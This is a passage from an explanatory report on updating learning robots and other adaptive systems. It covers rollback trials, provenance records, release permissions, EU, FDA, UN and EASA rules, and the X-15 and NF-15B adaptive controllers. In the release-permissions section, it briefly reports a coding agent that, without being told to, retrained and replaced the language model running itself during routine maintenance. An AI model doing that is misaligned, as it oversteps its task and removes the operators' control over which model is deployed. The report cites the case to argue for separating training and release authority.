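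The group acknowledges that the zeros follow from the setup, because the comparison software has no step for restoring the old version. Each planted error also sends the program down a fixed path, so 50 repetitions give little more evidence than one about whether the record matches the machine. The experiment is good evidence that the code works at the 12 points its designers thought of, but it shows very little about how often real releases would go wrong.

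The method can also fail partway through a rollback, because it handles errors only while the update program is running. If the operating system kills that program after it has restored version 12 but before it writes the entry, the restoration goes unrecorded and the record may still show an open trial. Someone then has to inspect the machine and correct the mismatch by hand. The software could avoid this by writing a journal to disk before each change and reading it after a restart, but the group has not built one.

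In the trials, the "machine" was an entry in a software table of active versions. The weights in a real arm's memory could differ from the version listed in that table, for example if the arm was offline during the update. As a simple precaution, each arm could calculate the fingerprint of its loaded weights before every order and send it to the log.

Nobody has tested the method on a fleet. In the proposed design, each controller runs its own trial and keeps its own record, and a coordinator promotes the new version only if every controller reports that it is ready. A missing report counts as a refusal. If each of 100 arms had its own controller, each with a 1% chance of failing or not replying, only about 37% of good releases (0.99^100) would go through. The design also lets a controller keep the new version while waiting for the coordinator, and that wait could exceed the deadline in step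 3. Using smaller groups of arms would block fewer good releases, but the designers would still have to decide whether the deadline or the coordinator takes precedence.

### Tracing a version back to its data

An accurate log entry showing that version 13 was in control doesn't explain why that version behaves as it does. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that links each version of a robot policy to the recordings, training run, tests and release decision behind it.

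Language models review each recorded attempt, fixed rules help decide whether it may be used for training, and people settle the unclear cases. Before training starts, the software freezes the list of accepted recordings and their fingerprints. The new version's record links to that list, the training code, the parent version and the test results. A release ticket identifies the version to restore if necessary. When somebody corrects an earlier decision, the system adds a new entry and keeps the old one.

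Investigators could follow these links backwards from the packer's injury to the recordings from which version 13 learned its grip. If a recording labelled as a success turns out to show a crushed carton, they could also follow the links forwards to every later version trained on it.

The evaluation mostly concerned routine work. The system and the experts agreed on how to use 482 of 500 recorded attempts. The system admitted 2.1% of the 194 recordings that the experts had rejected. Across eight tasks, policies trained on its selections succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 93.1% for policies trained on the experts' selections, a difference of two trials in 480. With the system, two operators needed an average of 54.3 minutes for a cycle of 30 attempts, excluding training, instead of 130.2. Collecting the attempts took about 40 minutes either way, so nearly all the time saved was in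 reviewing and preparing data.

The history also helped in deciding what to record next. In a cube-stacking task, the final policy succeeded in 83.3% of trials when the planning software could draw on earlier rounds and 70.0% when it started from scratch each time. In a drawer-opening task, the rates were 78.9% and 66.7%.

These results suggest that an operator can keep detailed records without slowing its engineers. They don't show that the records help after an accident, because nobody used them to investigate one. *RoboLineage* acknowledges that its evaluation did not isolate the effects of the provenance records and release tickets, and did not cover distributed fleets. A mock accident like the one with the exoskeleton would be a better test. Researchers could add a batch of bad recordings to the training data, release the resulting policy in a simulator, and measure how long investigators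 take to find the batch.

Leaving out the links saves too little storage to justify it. In the 500-attempt test, the raw recordings averaged 72.6 MiB each, and the structured records added 68 KiB, or 0.09%. At these sizes, a warehouse that packs 2,000 orders an hour would produce about 140 GiB of recordings but only about 130 MiB of records each hour. The operator can keep the records permanently and overwrite the recordings.

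Flight recorders overwrite old data too. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), they typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds. A few hours would be too short for the warehouse, where a customer may report crushed goods a week later. Staff also need a way to stop the overwriting as soon as someone is hurt.

### Who may release a new version

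A record is weaker evidence if the people under investigation could have changed it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a log written by an operator's own software to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. The crew may be honest and careful, but a flight recorder is more trustworthy because someone else builds it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes adding a measurement from secure hardware, which the hardware's maker vouches for. On the warehouse arm, such hardware could sign the fingerprint of the loaded weights, but it could not show that the tests in version 13's record were any good.

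The operator also has to decide who may load new weights onto an arm. If new weights go from training to the working robots without a release decision, as in both fleet experiments, anyone who can alter the training can alter every robot's behaviour.

Irregular's September 2026 report, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, describes a coding agent that was given routine maintenance and, without being told to, retrained and replaced the language model that powered both the application and the agent itself. Permission to train should therefore be separate from permission to release, whether an engineer, an automatic learner or a software agent does the training.

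| Who or what | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Read accepted data and save candidates | Install anything on a working arm |
| Release process | Install a version that has an approval entry | Change weights or approve a version |
| Approver | Accept or refuse a candidate | Approve a candidate they trained |
| Shift supervisor | Restore an earlier approved version | Install a new one |

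All four may add entries to the record, but none may edit or delete old ones. The arm can enforce part of this by loading only weights whose fingerprint has a valid approval. Seyedkazemi Ardebili includes a similar rule for software agents, called maker-checker, under which one party proposes a change and another must approve it.

Separate permissions slow releases, and a small company may have only one engineer who understands the policy. That engineer can still train the candidate if someone else checks the test evidence and holds the release key. In an emergency, such as when version 13 is crushing goods, a supervisor should be able to restore version 12 without waiting for the approver, as long as the log shows who did it and when.

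## What regulators allow to change without a new approval

Even after version 13 has passed its tests and review, the law can treat the robot arm running it as a new machine that needs another assessment. Regulators of robots, medical devices and road vehicles broadly agree that an update needs no new approval if the original approval covered it or if it doesn't affect what they approved. They differ on how much a manufacturer can plan in advance, who checks the result, and whether it must be possible to roll the update back. Several of the rules had not yet taken effect in early December 2026.

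### When an updated robot becomes a new machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply to robot arms from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It calls an update a "substantial modification" only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
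2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The hazard or risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

Teaching the arm to grip a pouch from the side would probably not meet the third condition. If the warehouse doubled the arm's speed and therefore had to add a light curtain and connect it to the safety controls, the change would meet all four conditions unless the manufacturer had planned for it.

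The definition can exclude a learned update that makes a robot more dangerous. Suppose version 13 makes the arm drop heavy boxes more often than version 12 did, increasing the risk to a packer's feet. The obvious remedy is to restore version 12, not to install a guard. If no new guard is required, the fourth condition isn't met, so the update isn't a substantial modification and this test wouldn't trigger a new assessment. The manufacturer's other safety duties would still apply.

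A business that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine. If the warehouse retrained the policy itself and the change counted as substantial, it would have to carry out the assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the arm complies. If the arm retrains itself overnight on the warehouse's data with the manufacturer's software, it isn't obvious which company made the modification. Companies that want robots to learn on customers' premises should settle this in the contract.

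### What a safety function may learn

The Machinery Regulation has stricter rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but it doesn't define the term. The term could cover only machines whose behaviour keeps changing in service, or it could also cover a network that engineers trained and then froze, such as version 12. The certification company Intertek (2025) warns that it covers far more than many technologists would assume. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the European Commission planned to publish its guide to the regulation in the last quarter of 2026 and had already released draft chapters on some requirements.

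Self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function need an assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. A safety function is one that protects people from a risk. The notified body can examine the design, the manufacturer's quality system or each machine.

A network that only chooses how to grip goods doesn't perform a safety function. If a separate, fixed layer limits the arm's speed and force, the manufacturer can usually do its own assessment of the arm. But a network that uses camera images to decide whether a person is close enough for the arm to slow down needs outside assessment if it counts as self-evolving. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep learning out of the safety layer.

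The regulation also limits learning directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The original risk assessment must include hazards the manufacturer could foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.

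These provisions come close to requiring a safety envelope that holds for every version, but they don't explicitly require rollback. Restoring version 12 would be one way to correct an arm, but stopping the arm and installing a repaired version 14 might also satisfy the rule.

The record-keeping rules have a gap that could matter after an accident. The control system must keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload, but self-evolving machines must keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for only one year. If a robot arm injured a packer in March 2027 and an inspector asked for the records in June 2028, the log would still list the version of the safety software, but the manufacturer could lawfully have deleted the data on what that software decided.

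The policy that chose the arm's movements may not count as safety software, in which case the five-year version log needn't include it. A separate provision requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software, but sets no period for keeping it. The five-year and one-year records also exist only to demonstrate compliance to an authority that makes a reasoned request. An operator that wants to investigate its own accidents should keep the fuller records described in the previous section.

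IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked for the control-system requirements to start later because many of the supporting standards would not be ready in time. An amendment in July 2026 did not change the start date. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that standards on AI under the regulation are still unavailable, but the safety requirements apply in full. Manufacturers will therefore have to show compliance without agreed technical standards to follow.

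### The AI Act and systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own test for when a changed "high-risk" system needs a new assessment. High-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

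The amendment also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct reach, apart from a few articles. The German occupational-safety body KAN describes this in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late proposal that long remained contentious. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as logging, human oversight and robustness, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not list the AI Act's rule on reassessing changed systems among those provisions, so the machinery test described above seems likely to remain the relevant one for a robot arm. Vehicles and aircraft also fall mainly under their own laws. The AI Act's rule on changes is therefore most directly relevant to medical devices.

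Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the act published online by the European Commission, gives the conditions: the provider must have determined the changes in advance, and the original assessment must have covered them. Suppose a hospital ventilator learns how quickly to adjust each patient's oxygen. If its manufacturer specified the permitted range and the learning rule, and the assessment covered both, the ventilator can adapt within that range and still count as the same system. If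 it also starts adjusting air pressure, it is making a change that the assessment did not cover.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, examines which changes to an AI system require a new assessment. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to CERRE's work on this. According to CERRE, providers can choose a broad initial assessment, which costs more at first but leaves room for later updates, or a narrow one, which is easier to obtain but soon stops covering updates. CERRE wants the European Commission to publish criteria and examples of changes that do and don't require a new assessment, as European authorities already do for medical-device software.

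CERRE cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which even a substantial modification doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects it leaves unaffected. This works well when a company replaces a motor. But when it retrains a network, nobody can tell from the weights which aspects were unaffected, so the manufacturer may have to repeat most behavioural tests to find out.

Three other articles apply to high-risk systems in service:

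- Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. If the ventilator always gives older patients extra oxygen, its records will contain nothing about how they would have done with less, and further training could reinforce the habit. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible.
- Article 12 requires automatic logging throughout the system's lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations that may create a risk or amount to a substantial modification. For the ventilator, they should show when learning has moved outside its assessed range.
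- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, override its output and stop it safely. The people in charge must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require anybody to approve each new version, so a ventilator could satisfy it while updating itself every night.

The act could also discourage useful updates. If a manufacturer sells at least one unit of a model before the high-risk duties begin, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company with an ageing product might therefore leave a known weakness in place because repairing it properly would bring the product under the new rules.

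When a candidate needs a new assessment, the manufacturer may want evidence from a limited release before applying for approval, but the AI Act's exemption for research and testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The July amendment extended a supervised route for such tests to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. For machinery, vehicles and aircraft, member states may permit such tests under national frameworks, but they must first notify the Commission of those frameworks. A company therefore can't assume that a trial on five machines is exempt in the EU because it is small.

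### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (*change plan*) with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

The legal basis is section 515C of the federal law on medical devices, which Congress added in 2022. The FDA explained in a webinar that the section covers every type of device, not only those with AI. A change must be consistent with the plan, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective. Following every agreed step therefore doesn't excuse an update that harms patients.

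The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August of that year. It is a set of recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance recommends three parts. Here is how they might look for an invented insulin pump that measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the dose by itself:

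| Part of the plan | What it contains | Possible entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the blood-sugar predictor up to four times a year on data from more patients. Keep the same sensor, patient group and maximum dose |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, validate and introduce them | Test on patients whose data played no part in training. Accept no increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the original or current version. Release to 100 pumps first |
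| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks | Better control after meals, but possibly too much insulin overnight. A fixed rule blocks doses that would remain dangerous even if the pump then stopped |

The comparison with the original version is meant to prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline through approved updates described earlier. The fixed rule is outside the plan, and no update may change it.

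With this plan, the manufacturer could retrain the predictor in March, test it and release it without another application. It couldn't use the plan to connect a different sensor, because the description doesn't include one. It also couldn't start selling the pump for small children, who respond differently to insulin and were not part of the approved use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

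The guidance allows for automatic updates, but manufacturers should specify whether software will introduce a change by itself or with a person involved. They should also specify whether every device will receive the same change or devices will differ by hospital or patient. If they differ, manufacturers need to explain which local conditions justify the difference.

An insulin pump might adjust its estimate of how strongly its user responds to insulin. A plan could describe this as an automatic, patient-specific change and limit the estimate to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its starting value. The manufacturer would then have to show that the pump is safe throughout that range, because 10,000 pumps could soon have 10,000 different settings. If each pump instead retrained its whole network on its user, the manufacturer would have 10,000 networks to test, some with very little data. Site-specific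 updates raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since a model tuned to one hospital may have only a few hundred patients in its test set.

It is unclear how many authorised devices have a change plan, or whether any of them learns continuously in use. The existence of the procedure therefore does not show that regulators have accepted a pump or ventilator that updates its own network at the bedside. The three-part structure suits discrete versions much better than continuous learning, because the manufacturer has to validate a modification before introducing it.

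### Vehicles that update overnight

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates to road vehicles in countries that apply it. The approval authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing updates, for up to three years at a time, rather than examining every update. The manufacturer uses that system to determine what each update affects.

A manufacturer can release a vehicle software update without going back to the approval authority unless the update affects something the authority approved, such as the braking or steering system. In that case, the authority may extend the existing approval or require a new one. A software identification number links the vehicle's software to its approval, and the manufacturer has to record which versions belong to that number.

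If an update fails or stops partway, the regulation requires that the vehicle be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The vehicle must also have enough power to finish the update, including any recovery. If installing the update while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the installation has finished. Afterwards, the user must be told whether the update succeeded.

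But "failed" here refers to the installation. Tesla's beta 10.3 could install correctly and still brake for obstacles that weren't there. A car that stores two copies of its software would meet the restoration requirement if it switched back after a corrupted download, even if it couldn't detect that the new version drove worse. Operators still need a rule for rolling back an update that installs correctly but performs badly.

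The United States doesn't apply this regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts mainly through recalls, as it did in the Tesla and Waymo cases.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum also voted for rules on approving automated driving systems themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need a safety management system and a *safety case*, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

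The treaty procedure for adopting the rules wasn't complete in early December, despite headlines in June saying they had been adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027. A proposal for a parallel Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, track and road tests, followed by monitoring and reporting after deployment.

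A safety case could be a good basis for approving updates, because it shows which evidence supports which claim. If version 13 of a driving policy changes how a car handles roundabouts, the manufacturer can find every claim that relied on the old roundabout tests. If the update retrained a network, the manufacturer would also have to check the claims about motorways, since retraining may change behaviour the engineers didn't intend to change.

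### Aircraft

European aviation guidance is the most restrictive on learning in service. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on AI covered models that engineers train and freeze before approval. It offered no way to approve a model that keeps learning in flight.

The agency has since proposed widening the scope. In its announcement of the proposed Issue 03, EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", including operations where the human user may not be present. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. The announcement doesn't mention learning during operation. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can take place entirely in a simulator before engineers freeze the result, so including it doesn't mean that a flight controller may change its weights in flight.

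Binding rules are at an earlier stage. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA's first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation. For now, an airline should expect an improved learned model to arrive as a new version, approved through the ordinary process for design changes.

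### The rules side by side

| Rules, and their status in early December 2026 | What may change without a new approval | Who approves it | Is a way back required? | What must be logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US change plans for medical devices (available now) | Changes described in an authorised plan, if the device stays safe and effective | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer tests each change | Not one of the three parts, but the protocol can include it | Changes and test results, in the manufacturer's quality records |
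| EU AI Act (product duties start 2 August 2028) | Changes planned and covered in the first assessment | The provider, with an outside body where product law requires one | No, though backup or fail-safe plans are an option | Events throughout the system's lifetime |
| EU Machinery Regulation (starts 20 January 2027) | Anything short of a substantial modification, within the safety limits | The manufacturer, with an outside body for self-evolving safety functions | Not by name, but people must always be able to correct the machine | Safety-software versions for five years, and safety decisions of self-evolving machines for one |
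| UN Regulation 156 on vehicle updates (in force) | Updates that don't affect approved systems | The authority certifies the process, and the manufacturer assesses each update | Yes, or a safe state, if installation fails | Versions, and each update's effect on approved systems |
| European aviation guidance (still developing) | No published route for learning in flight | EASA, or an approved design organisation for minor changes | No rule specific to learning in flight | The approved software configuration |

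Only the vehicle rules explicitly require a way to restore a working state after an update fails, and they cover the easier kind of failure. None of the five requires a person outside the company to look at every new version.

### Too narrow for real learning?

Developers of learning machines can object that a change plan permits only the improvements somebody anticipated. The most useful lessons are often unexpected. Nobody at the warehouse knew in January that a supplier would switch to soft pouches in spring, so a plan listing the items its arm could learn to pack would have excluded the update the arm needed.

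A well-written plan can avoid this by describing how the arm will be retrained, and within what limits, instead of what it will learn. The plan might allow the manufacturer to use recorded failures to retrain the arm for any sealed item under two kilograms. The caps on speed and force would stay the same, and the arm would undergo a fixed test on old and new goods. The pouch would qualify even though nobody had foreseen it. A plan like this can fit the FDA's three parts if the description is specific enough to test.

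The objection still holds for fast, open-ended learning. The 16-robot fleet described earlier replaced its policy too often for anyone to validate each version. A manufacturer also could not plan the limits of a household robot that might learn any task its owner demonstrated. Regulators could in principle approve the learning rule itself, but only if the whole permitted range can be tested, as it can for a motor gain that adjusts between 0.8 and 1.2.

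The cost of doing so grows very quickly. A controller with one adjustable setting has two extremes to test. With n settings, the number of combinations of extremes is:

combinations = 2^n

Ten settings, each tested at its two extremes, give 1,024 combinations. At 60 trials each and the pace of the RoboDojo benchmark, a little over a minute per trial, testing them all on one robot would take about 48 days of continuous running. Even then, the worst behaviour might occur between the extremes. A policy with 300 million adjustable weights has far too many combinations to test this way, so regulators have to rely on tests of each finished version or on a separate safety layer that doesn't depend on the weights.

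### Approval for changes nobody has seen

The opposite criticism is that a regulator who accepts a plan is approving software that doesn't exist yet. When the FDA authorises the insulin pump's plan, it can't examine the predictor that the manufacturer will train two years later. The manufacturer collects the data, runs the tests and judges whether the new predictor falls within the plan, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

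Supporters can fairly reply that the regulator has approved the test, and that an update which fails it shouldn't reach patients. Regulators already judge the first version by evidence about its behaviour rather than by reading its weights, and a good protocol produces the same kind of evidence for the next version. Requiring a full application for every update could also leave patients with a pump with faults the manufacturer already knows how to fix.

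This reply depends on how good the test is and how often the manufacturer will use it. The pump's plan allows 20 updates over five years, and the risk of wrongly passing at least one harmful version grows with each test. A regulator should ask for an error budget covering the whole plan, and for an end date or a maximum number of updates. It could also ask to see the results of the first few updates before release, then examine a random sample of later ones. These checks would give the regulator some evidence about whether the manufacturer applies its protocol honestly.

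A harder problem arises when an update improves one device and disrupts another. CERRE describes an invented hospital where four AI systems from different companies share information. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The company that makes the risk estimator then recalibrates it on newer patients, under an approved plan, and its estimates for elderly people become more accurate.

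Recalibrating the risk score changes the meaning of the alarm system's input, although the alarm system itself stays the same. Suppose its designers set it to closely monitor patients with scores above 10%, and the recalibration lowers a frail patient's score from 12% to 9%. The new score may be more accurate, but the alarm system now takes longer to alert a nurse. This can happen even if every company followed its own plan and no single device underwent a substantial modification.

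The same could happen in the warehouse if version 13 placed boxes on the conveyor at a slightly different angle and a second robot, trained on the old angle, began to miss them. A change plan should therefore list the systems that use the updated machine's output, and require notice to their operators and a test of the whole chain. The company that makes the update can't run that test alone, because the other systems belong to somebody else. The hospital or warehouse has to be able to refuse the update until the test is done.

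## The trade-off between adaptation and predictability

An update that improves a machine can also make it harder to predict, because people rely on its old behaviour. "Predictable" can mean that engineers can bound what the machine will do, that people near it can anticipate its movements, or that machines of the same model behave alike.

An update can raise average success and worsen all three kinds of predictability. The warehouse arm's version 13 completed 16 more test picks than version 12. Suppose it did so by taking a shorter path. Version 12 always lifted goods 60 cm straight up before turning, so engineers could say exactly how much room the arm needed. Version 13 turns while it lifts, at a height that depends on the item, and nobody knows the lowest height at which it will turn. Packers had also learned to reach past the arm for tape when it paused at the top of each lift, but version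 13 doesn't pause. If each arm then keeps learning from its own bins, arm 7 may start to swing left around a post while arm 41 swings right, and a packer who changes stations will guess wrong.

A locked policy can still be unpredictable. A frozen network can react strangely to a scene nobody tested, and if a hundred identical robot arms run that network, they will all react the same way.

### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

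Engineers have dealt with this trade-off longest in aircraft. From 1959 to 1968, NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15, a rocket plane that reached 354,200 feet. A small movement of its tail turned the aircraft sharply in thick air but did almost nothing near the top of a high flight. Two of the three X-15s used conventional control settings, and the third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96.

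NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation, and the controller moved the tail to correct any difference:

tail movement = gain × (desired rate − actual rate)

The controller raised the gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, a sign that it was on the verge of instability. If the oscillation grew past a preset level, the controller lowered the gain. This let it find a suitable setting without measuring the air.

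This made the aircraft more predictable for engineers. It responded to the stick in nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic conditions, and designers didn't need to know its aerodynamics precisely. The controller still worked when engineers coated one side of the tail with experimental material that made that side an inch thicker than the other. NASA considered the adaptive aircraft better than the other two for flights out of the atmosphere.

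However, pilots lost some of the cues they were used to. In the other X-15s, a pilot had to keep pulling back on the stick as the aircraft slowed for landing, and could feel the loss of speed in that pull. The MH-96 held the nose steady by itself, so pilots no longer had to pull, and just after levelling off they had to push instead. This felt so unnatural that pilots trimmed the nose down beforehand to get back some of the old feel.

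The controller also had a dangerous fault. It set the gain by monitoring oscillations in a certain frequency band. A large, slow command could overload the electronics and hide those oscillations, causing the gain to rise above the safe value. The tail surfaces moved at their maximum rate but still lagged behind the commands, which kept the oscillation going. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, a problem in one could leave no control for the other. On two flights, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

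### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams piloted the adaptive aircraft on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr write in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that one minute after launch, an electric arc in the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and Adams reported losing the pitch and roll dampers. Ground controllers acknowledged his reports but told him he was doing well.

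During this time the aircraft slowly turned off course. Adams had switched his main display to a mode pilots seldom used, and the evidence suggests he read it as if it were in the normal mode. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the control room had no display of heading, so nobody there could see the error either. The aircraft entered a spin at 230,000 feet and five times the speed of sound.

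The aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, and Adams had a good chance of recovering and landing. Seven seconds later, according to Barshi and colleagues' timeline, the MH-96 controller began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. This oscillation kept the controller from lowering the pitch gain as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, killing Adams.

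The MH-96 therefore destroyed the aircraft, although it didn't start the accident. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the final oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required. That is a lot to expect of a pilot under such an extreme workload. The controller's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

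The accident also shows that keeping adaptation within fixed bounds does not guarantee safety. The MH-96 adjusted just one gain for each axis of rotation, and each gain had a fixed minimum and maximum. But a gain that suits very thin air is far too high in a steep dive, even if it is within the permitted range. When engineers test both ends of a range, they have to do so in every condition the machine might meet, including sudden changes between them.

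### Neural networks in an F-15

In 2006, NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 whose neural networks adjusted its controls in flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, explain that the aim was to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft without telling the software what had broken. A conventional controller did most of the work, and the networks added corrections. They updated each weight 80 times a second:

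change in W = −G × (e × B + L × e × W) × dt

Here W is the weight, e is the error in the aircraft's response, B is the network's input, G sets the speed of learning, L is a damping term and dt is the time step. The engineers limited the size of the weights and added a *dead zone* so that the networks ignored small errors. A separate monitor allowed large, gradual changes in the networks' commands, but it restricted sudden changes and disconnected the research system if the sudden changes persisted.

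To simulate damage, the team froze one half of the horizontal tail in place. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10, with ratings below 4 counting as satisfactory. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings for precise tracking:

| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
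|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from neutral | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from neutral | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The networks gave no consistent improvement. In Pilot A's best case, they made the aircraft more responsive and cut the unwanted roll from a pitch command by about 30%. In two of Pilot B's flights, the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as the pilot tried to correct it.

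Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one weight, which fed the aircraft's rolling motion into its pitch control. A larger value for a second weight would have restored a normal roll response, but that weight hardly changed during the task because the roll errors fell inside the dead zone. The dead zone, intended to stop the networks from overreacting to small errors, also stopped them from correcting a problem they had helped to cause. A smaller dead zone might have fixed the rocking but could have made the learning too sensitive.

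The two pilots flew the same aircraft with the same simulated damage, yet the networks ended up with different weights. Two pilots are too few to show why, but the way each pilot used the stick probably mattered, since it determined which errors the networks learned from. If so, identical warehouse arms that learn from different packers could also end up behaving differently.

The pilots adapted too. Pilot A's rating for the first failure improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the networks off, and the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This made the networks look less useful, because the pilots had already dealt with part of the problem. A machine that changes its response may also undo a person's successful adjustment.

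Bomben and colleagues found that the networks didn't harm handling when nothing had failed, but the amount of tuning they needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

### Why certification remained difficult

*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains why regulators had not approved any flight controller that learns for civilian use in US airspace. Jacklin lists 25 tasks in the aviation software standard of the time, six of which he considers harder for adaptive systems: defining the required performance, defining the detailed requirements, planning the verification, writing the test cases, planning the certification and collecting data over the software's life. The other 19, such as supplying the source code, are no harder than usual, although complexity makes analysing failures more work.

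Requirements come first because engineers test a controller against them. Engineers have established measures of how far a conventional controller is from instability, but for a controller that changes its own gains, these measures apply only to one moment at a time. A requirement such as "recover from wing damage" can't be tested until someone specifies how much damage, at what speed and how quickly the controller must recover.

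Showing that the controller learns correctly and fast enough is also difficult. A mathematical proof may show that the aircraft eventually returns to stable flight, but a pilot close to the ground needs to know how soon. Such proofs also assume a known model of the aircraft, which damage can invalidate. Faster learning could help, but it can also cause oscillation when the sensors are noisy.

Once the controller works well, its errors shrink until they are mostly sensor noise, and further learning may fit that noise. Engineers can inject small disturbances to give the controller useful data, but the aircraft then flies less steadily. They can also stop the controller from learning when errors are small, as they did on the F-15.

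Jacklin also points out a problem with backup systems. Safety-critical aircraft software often uses two different programs to calculate the same answer, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two learning controllers could disagree when neither is faulty, because they are reaching the same safe result by different routes.

Aviation's accepted alternative is *gain scheduling*. Engineers calculate a set of gains for each flight condition beforehand, test each set, and let the computer select the right one in flight. This handles expected changes in speed and altitude very well, but it can't cover every kind of damage.

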